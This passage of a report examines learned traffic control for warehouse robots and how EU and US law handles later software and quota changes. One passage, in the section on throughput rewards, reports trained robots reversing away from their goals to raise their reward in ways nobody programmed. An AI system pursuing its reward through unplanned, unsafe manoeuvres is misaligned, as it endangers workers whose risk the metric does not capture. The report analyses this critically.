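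Those smaller gains could still be valuable. Han Zheng, the lead author, told MIT News that even a 2% or 3% gain can have a huge impact in a giant warehouse. MIT News describes the system, which Symbotic funded, as still far from real-world use.

Removing robots can help as much as ranking them better. On the Symbotic-style map, 100 robots with learned rankings completed about 1,540 tasks, but 120 robots completed about 1,360.

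Müller's dissertation reached a similar conclusion about deadlock. It compared conventional methods with reinforcement learning on simple grids and in separate simulation software. Learning worked best when the robots trained with shared information and then each acted on its own observations. This approach beat fixed rules in complex, congested layouts. Fixed rules remained competitive in simpler layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, because they needed less computing power. An operator who can widen the aisles or run fewer robots may therefore be able to keep fixed rules, which are easier for engineers to check than a trained model.

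### What a reward for throughput leaves out

The MIT and Symbotic network learned from a reward that can be written as

reward = −(average distance to the next destinations + 1,000 × share of robots stalled + 1,000 × share without a path)

If the average distance is 40 spaces, two robots in 100 are stalled, and one has no path, the reward is −(40 + 20 + 10) = −70. The network learns to choose rankings that bring this number closer to zero over time.

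This reward discourages jams, and fewer jams should give people fewer reasons to enter the robots' area. But the reward has no term for people entering, for hard braking or for how fast work reaches the people at the stations. The simulated robots also never need human help, so the network can't learn that some jams are more dangerous to clear than others.

Suppose one traffic system completes 1,000 deliveries an hour and needs a person to go in once per eight-hour shift, while another completes 1,030 and needs four visits. The second makes 240 more deliveries per shift, so it scores higher if the reward counts only throughput. It still scores higher if designers subtract 50 deliveries for each visit, because the three extra visits remove only 150, but it scores lower if they subtract 100. Designers could instead cap the number of visits and maximise throughput within that limit, which avoids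 having to decide how many deliveries a visit is worth. Either method requires a simulation that can predict when a jam needs a person, which in turn requires records of real interventions.

Better traffic control may also lead operators to add robots. On the Amazon-style map, going from 100 to 120 robots raised total output by about 6% with learned rankings, but by less than 1% with random rankings. An operator who adds robots could end up with as many jams as before and more robots around anyone who goes in to clear them.

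A hand-written planner with the same goal would have these gaps too, but training can also produce unplanned behaviour that raises the model's reward. In one simulation, researchers let a jam build up under random rankings and then switched to the trained network. Robots at the edge of the jam began to drive away from their destinations, which nobody had programmed them to do, and this let the trapped robots out. The manoeuvre was useful on a floor without people, but in a shared aisle a robot that suddenly reverses could surprise someone walking behind it, and a throughput figure would not show the danger.

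## Whether the rules cover machines and workplaces that change after approval

Suppose a warehouse opens with robots that meet every legal requirement. Within a year, its operator installs a new routing model, replaces the model that detects people, and raises the picking target from 300 items an hour to 350. Any of these changes could lead to injuries, but they fall under different rules. Of the three, the new detection model is the most likely to need an outside check under EU law. Neither the EU nor the United States requires outside approval for the higher target.

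### A new routing model

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Before a manufacturer sells a machine, it must assess the risks, show that the machine meets a list of safety requirements and attach the CE marking. For most machines, including most robots, the manufacturer may do this assessment itself. A company that builds machines for its own use has the same duties, so Amazon would count as the manufacturer of any robots it builds for its own European warehouses.

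A later change triggers a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. The definition has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
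4. The machine now needs added guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Many new routing models would fail at least one condition. A model fails the second if the manufacturer planned the retraining. It probably fails the third if it only shortens trips and the robots can still stop in time at every speed it uses.

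Under the fourth condition, a dangerous change can fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. Suppose the new model drives robots so fast that they can no longer stop within the scanner's field. The risk has increased, but an engineer can address it by lengthening the existing scanner's field. That changes a setting and adds no device, so on a literal reading the update isn't a substantial modification. The Regulation's introduction refers more loosely to "new significant protective measures", which might include a longer field.

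The result is clearer if the new routes pass parked forklifts with raised forks and each robot needs a second scanner connected to its stopping circuit. If the manufacturer hadn't planned this change, whoever installed the model must reassess the robots, document the result and declare that the robots comply. The installer doesn't have to repeat tests on other machines the change doesn't affect.

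Manufacturers have a good deal of influence over the second condition. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees, but doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A plan to retrain the model every three months gives only a schedule. A more useful plan would also set the maximum speed, the areas open to robots and the tests that each version must pass. A manufacturer that tried to plan for almost any update would have to assess the risks of all those updates.

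Some requirements limit later changes whether or not they are substantial:

- The manufacturer must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. This includes changes that the machine makes while learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.

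Under these rules, the vehicle in the 2019 AGV accident should have prevented someone from opening the closed area while a person was working there, or at least kept evidence of the change. It is less clear how the rules apply to fleet management software on a central server, because the duty to collect evidence concerns software installed on the machine. Several machines that work as a whole can count as one machine under the Regulation, and manufacturers must assess how they interact. A robot fleet may well qualify, but official guidance on whether the server is part of it would help.

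In the United States, the operator can install the routing model without asking anyone, because OSHA doesn't approve robots in advance. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance still apply. Where no specific rule fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA then has to prove that the hazard was recognised and that the employer could feasibly have reduced it. It usually tries to prove this only after a complaint or an accident.

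Voluntary standards are more detailed. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and R15.06 is the American version; both have 2025 editions. In each, one part covers how the maker should build the robot, and another covers how the integrator, the company that combines it with tools, fences and other machines, should make the whole installation safe. R15.08 divides the work similarly for mobile robots and also addresses the companies that use them. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including how to prepare the areas where they operate.

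The site owner is responsible for keeping the installation within the limits that the maker and integrator assumed. A new routing model can exceed those limits without any change to the hardware, for example by sending trucks down an aisle that the integrator had assessed as free of traffic. The owner or integrator should then reassess the aisle. Nobody has to send the result to OSHA, although the agency can use a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. A customer can also require compliance with the standard in its contract.

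These standards aren't designed around learned control. The performance levels in ISO 3691-4, for example, are better suited to parts that wear out than to trained models that handle some situations badly.

### A new model for detecting people

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The body must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine, but then it assesses only the learned system, not the whole robot. The manufacturer can choose whether the body examines the design, approves the manufacturer's quality system or checks each machine individually.

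The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in use. This fits its ordinary meaning, because a frozen model doesn't evolve after it is sold. The Regulation's introduction also refers to machines that can "learn to perform new actions" and to risks from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would be redundant, since the rule already specifies machine learning.

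On the broad reading, the rule covers any trained model. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from DTI, a Danish technology institute with its own certification body, adopts this as a working definition. It counts software that generalises from data, whether it is trained before or during use, because features such as dependence on data and opacity make learned systems hard to assess. Intertek (2025), a testing company, also argues that the concern is how learned systems behave, not when they learn. Both organisations sell assessments, so they would gain business from the broad reading. But their argument has force, because a frozen detector that can't recognise a crouching worker is just as dangerous as one that is still learning.

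The rule would also have little effect under the narrow reading. Intertek notes that only a small share of deployed systems learn continuously, and other parts of the Regulation already forbid hazardous changes during learning. A supporter of that reading could answer that lawmakers meant to single out a rare but especially difficult kind of system. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one is closer to the rule's purpose.

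The choice matters most when a frozen model is built into a robot. A detector sold separately falls into another category, protective devices that detect people. Its manufacturer may assess it without a notified body only if the detector follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no such standards exist yet for AI under the Regulation, so a learned detector sold separately would probably need an outside assessment anyway.

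| Learned detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, built into a robot | The manufacturer assesses it | A notified body assesses it |
| Frozen, sold separately | A notified body assesses it, unless European standards cover all the requirements | A notified body assesses it |
| Continues learning in use | A notified body assesses it | A notified body assesses it |

The European Commission hasn't yet resolved whether the rules cover machines and workplaces that change after approval. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* tracks the progress of the official guide to the law. On 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the official guide, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions and were still completing the explanation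 of autonomous mobile machines. The Commission expected to publish the full guide, which won't be legally binding, by the end of 2026.

The lack of standards also makes it unclear what proof a notified body should accept. European standards normally supply most of the technical details, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. A manufacturer that retrains every three months is unlikely to collect enough failure-free hours for each version. The notified body would have to rely on other evidence, such as staged encounters and replays of recorded data, and decide how much testing to require.

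Replacing the model isn't a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it, though the manufacturer must still make sure that the notified body's approval covers the new model. When an operator retrains the detector on images from its own site and the manufacturer hadn't planned for this, the change is a substantial modification if it increases the risk and makes further protection necessary. The operator can't know this without testing the new model, and an operator who wrongly assumes that the update is an improvement will see no reason for a new assessment.

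A camera that only slows the robot, while a conventional scanner still stops it, may also count as performing a safety function. The Regulation defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the risk assessment relies on the camera to reduce collisions, slowing the robot probably meets that definition. The manufacturer might avoid an outside check by describing the camera as traffic management and claiming no safety benefit. This would be a poor result, since adding a layer of protection requires much less evidence than replacing the scanner.

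After an accident, investigators should be able to find out which software was running. The Regulation requires records of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, it also requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for one year. Investigators who request the records 18 months after an accident may therefore learn which version failed to detect a person, but not what it did detect. On the narrow reading, the requirement to keep decision data wouldn't apply to a frozen detector.

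American law has no equivalent to the outside assessment. The operator can install the new detector under the same rules as the new routing model, and OSHA would normally examine the detector only if something went wrong.

### Why machinery moved out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment, or if the system is itself a product that needs one. A learned detector could therefore have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

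Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows, in the text it reproduces, that the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and several of its other duties, such as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It also explains that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

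Industry argues that one machine shouldn't need two assessments. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in its first year. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that campaigned for the change, bases the figure on a report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't show what an average robot maker would save. The complaint is still reasonable. EUROGIP describes how a manufacturer might have had to assess a people-detecting vision system under one law and then the complete machine under the other.

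Writing in *Social Europe*, the European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that lawmakers have replaced known requirements with ones nobody has seen. It also says standards can't fill the gap, because they explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one.

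The same amendment applies the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in other regulated products from 2 August 2028, so the two-year wait for machinery adds no delay of its own if the Commission meets its deadline. The danger is that the Commission will be late or will weaken the requirements, and the AI Act's own rules will no longer apply to machinery as a fallback.

In the forklift example too, the Machinery Regulation already requires a record of the system's safety decisions if "self-evolving" is read broadly. But the record's only purpose is to let the manufacturer show authorities that the machine complies, so this rule would give a driver or union representative no right to see it. The new requirements could improve on this if they give workers access.

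The confederation also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". The amendment excludes AI used only for purposes such as optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The forklift's emergency braking would still qualify because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

It is harder to tell whether a routing model is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that makes a gas appliance more efficient as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide, even though its purpose isn't safety. By the same reasoning, a routing model is a safety component if an error could send a robot into someone and nothing else would stop the robot.

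A routing model that counts as a safety component would be high-risk AI only if the machine also needed an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for learned systems that ensure safety functions, and most routing models aren't meant to protect anyone. A routing model could therefore be dangerous enough to count as a safety component without having to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. The manufacturer itself would still have to assess the danger, as it would for a fixed program.

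### A higher picking target

Raising a picker's target from 300 to 350 items an hour cuts the time for each item from 12 seconds to about 10.3 and adds 450 items over nine working hours. Both targets exceed the limit on movements that Amazon's Project Elderwand set. A target can rise without any change to the robots or their software, so the rules on pace concern automation and management in general.

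The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce workers' fatigue and stress as far as possible, and one of its principles is "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". A station where shelves arrive at a fixed speed the worker can't change would be hard to reconcile with that principle. Letting workers adjust the gap between shelves would help.

But this duty falls on the manufacturer when it designs the machine. A manager who raises the target on a whiteboard hasn't modified the machine. If the manager also shortens the gap between shelves, that is a digital change and may increase the risk of strains. It still wouldn't be a substantial modification, because the remedy is a longer gap or more rest, not a new guard or a stronger frame. The employer's general duties under workplace-safety law apply instead, and these usually leave the employer to assess the risk.

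The United States has no federal limit on repetitive work. OSHA issued a standard on strain injuries in 2000, but Congress repealed it the next year, so the agency relies on the general duty clause. In January 2023, OSHA cited Amazon over strain hazards at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York (OSHA, *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*, 2023). Doug Parker, then head of the agency, said Amazon had created processes "designed for speed" (WorkCompCentral, *OSHA Hits Amazon With Sweep of Inspections, Citations*). Later that year, OSHA described similar hazards at a New Jersey site (OSHA, *Federal inspectors again find ergonomic hazards, inadequate medical care*, 2023).

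Amazon and OSHA settled the federal strain cases in December 2024. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to take measures against strain injuries, such as assessing the risks of particular jobs, across its sites under federal jurisdiction. OSHA withdrew most of the citations. The settlement sets no maximum number of items per hour, so Amazon could raise a target without OSHA's approval. A risk assessment might still identify the new pace as a problem, but in any new case OSHA would have to prove that the pace was hazardous, which Washington state failed to do in its own case against Amazon.

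California and New York have laws specifically on warehouse quotas. Employers must give workers a written description of the quotas that apply to them, and workers can ask for data on their own speed. A quota must not prevent workers from taking breaks or going to the toilet. An employer that raises a quota should therefore tell workers in writing, but it doesn't have to show that the new quota is safe.

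The protection for breaks may do little to limit pace. A picker who spends five minutes in the toilet falls about 29 items behind a target of 350 an hour. To make that up over the next eight hours, the picker needs fewer than four extra items an hour, or about 1% more. An employer could argue that the target doesn't prevent anyone from going to the toilet, even if the pace strains pickers' shoulders.

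Employers also dispute whether their targets are quotas. In June 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues. The commissioner rejected this argument, and Amazon appealed. If a comparison with colleagues doesn't count as a quota, an employer can raise the expected pace without having to disclose it.

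New York's quota law took effect in June 2023, and Newsday reported that its sponsors had cited injury rates at Amazon's warehouses in the state. A second law, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring a review of pace, because large warehouse employers must assess and reduce the risk of strain injuries. Raising a target from 300 to 350 should lead an employer to review an assessment based on 300. But the employer arranges the assessment and doesn't need the state's permission to raise the target.

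Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. On 6 October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate Amazon (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). The department opened an investigation in early November at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers. Open Society Foundations (2026), which funds the union's organising, reports that workers there accuse Amazon of sidestepping one of the two state laws and ignoring the other.

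One of those workers, Wajdy Bzezi, repeatedly hit his hand on a metal shelf while grabbing items. In 2024 he developed a condition that locks the fingers, and he couldn't work for nearly a year and a half. Neither his account nor the opening of an investigation establishes that Amazon broke the law. To settle the matter, the department would need the written quotas, the records of workers' speed and any assessments of strain risks. Any finding of violations would come more than three years after the quota law took effect.

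### Which changes can pass without review

| Change | EU from 20 January 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New routing model | The manufacturer covers planned updates in its own risk assessment. An unplanned update needs a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification. | No prior approval. The operator should check the change against the voluntary standards. |
| New detection model | A notified body assesses models that learn in use, and possibly all trained models. A planned update may fall under the existing approval. | No prior approval. The operator should check the change against the voluntary standards. |
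| Higher picking target | No new assessment of the machine. The employer assesses the risk under workplace-safety law. | No prior approval. California and New York require written notice of quotas, and New York also requires large employers to assess strain risks. |

The higher target is the easiest change to make, since no outsider has to examine it before it takes effect. A routing model can usually avoid an outside check too, if the manufacturer planned the update or the robots need no new protective devices. In Europe, a new kind of learned detector is the most likely of the three to need an outside check, but a frozen one built into a robot could avoid it on the narrow reading. In the United States, all three changes can go ahead without outside approval.

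Only the outside check for self-evolving systems is specific to learned control. The test for a substantial modification applies equally to a fixed program, and the quota laws apply even to warehouses without robots. The strictest review therefore covers a technology with little recorded harm, while the pace of work receives the least review even though it is much more strongly linked to injuries. The European Union has a reason to check detectors before accidents occur, because it can require outside assessment of a serious potential risk when methods for judging a new technology are still uncertain. That doesn't justify leaving the pace of work unexamined. An operator could include the picking target in the robots' risk assessment and repeat the assessment whenever the target or the robots change.
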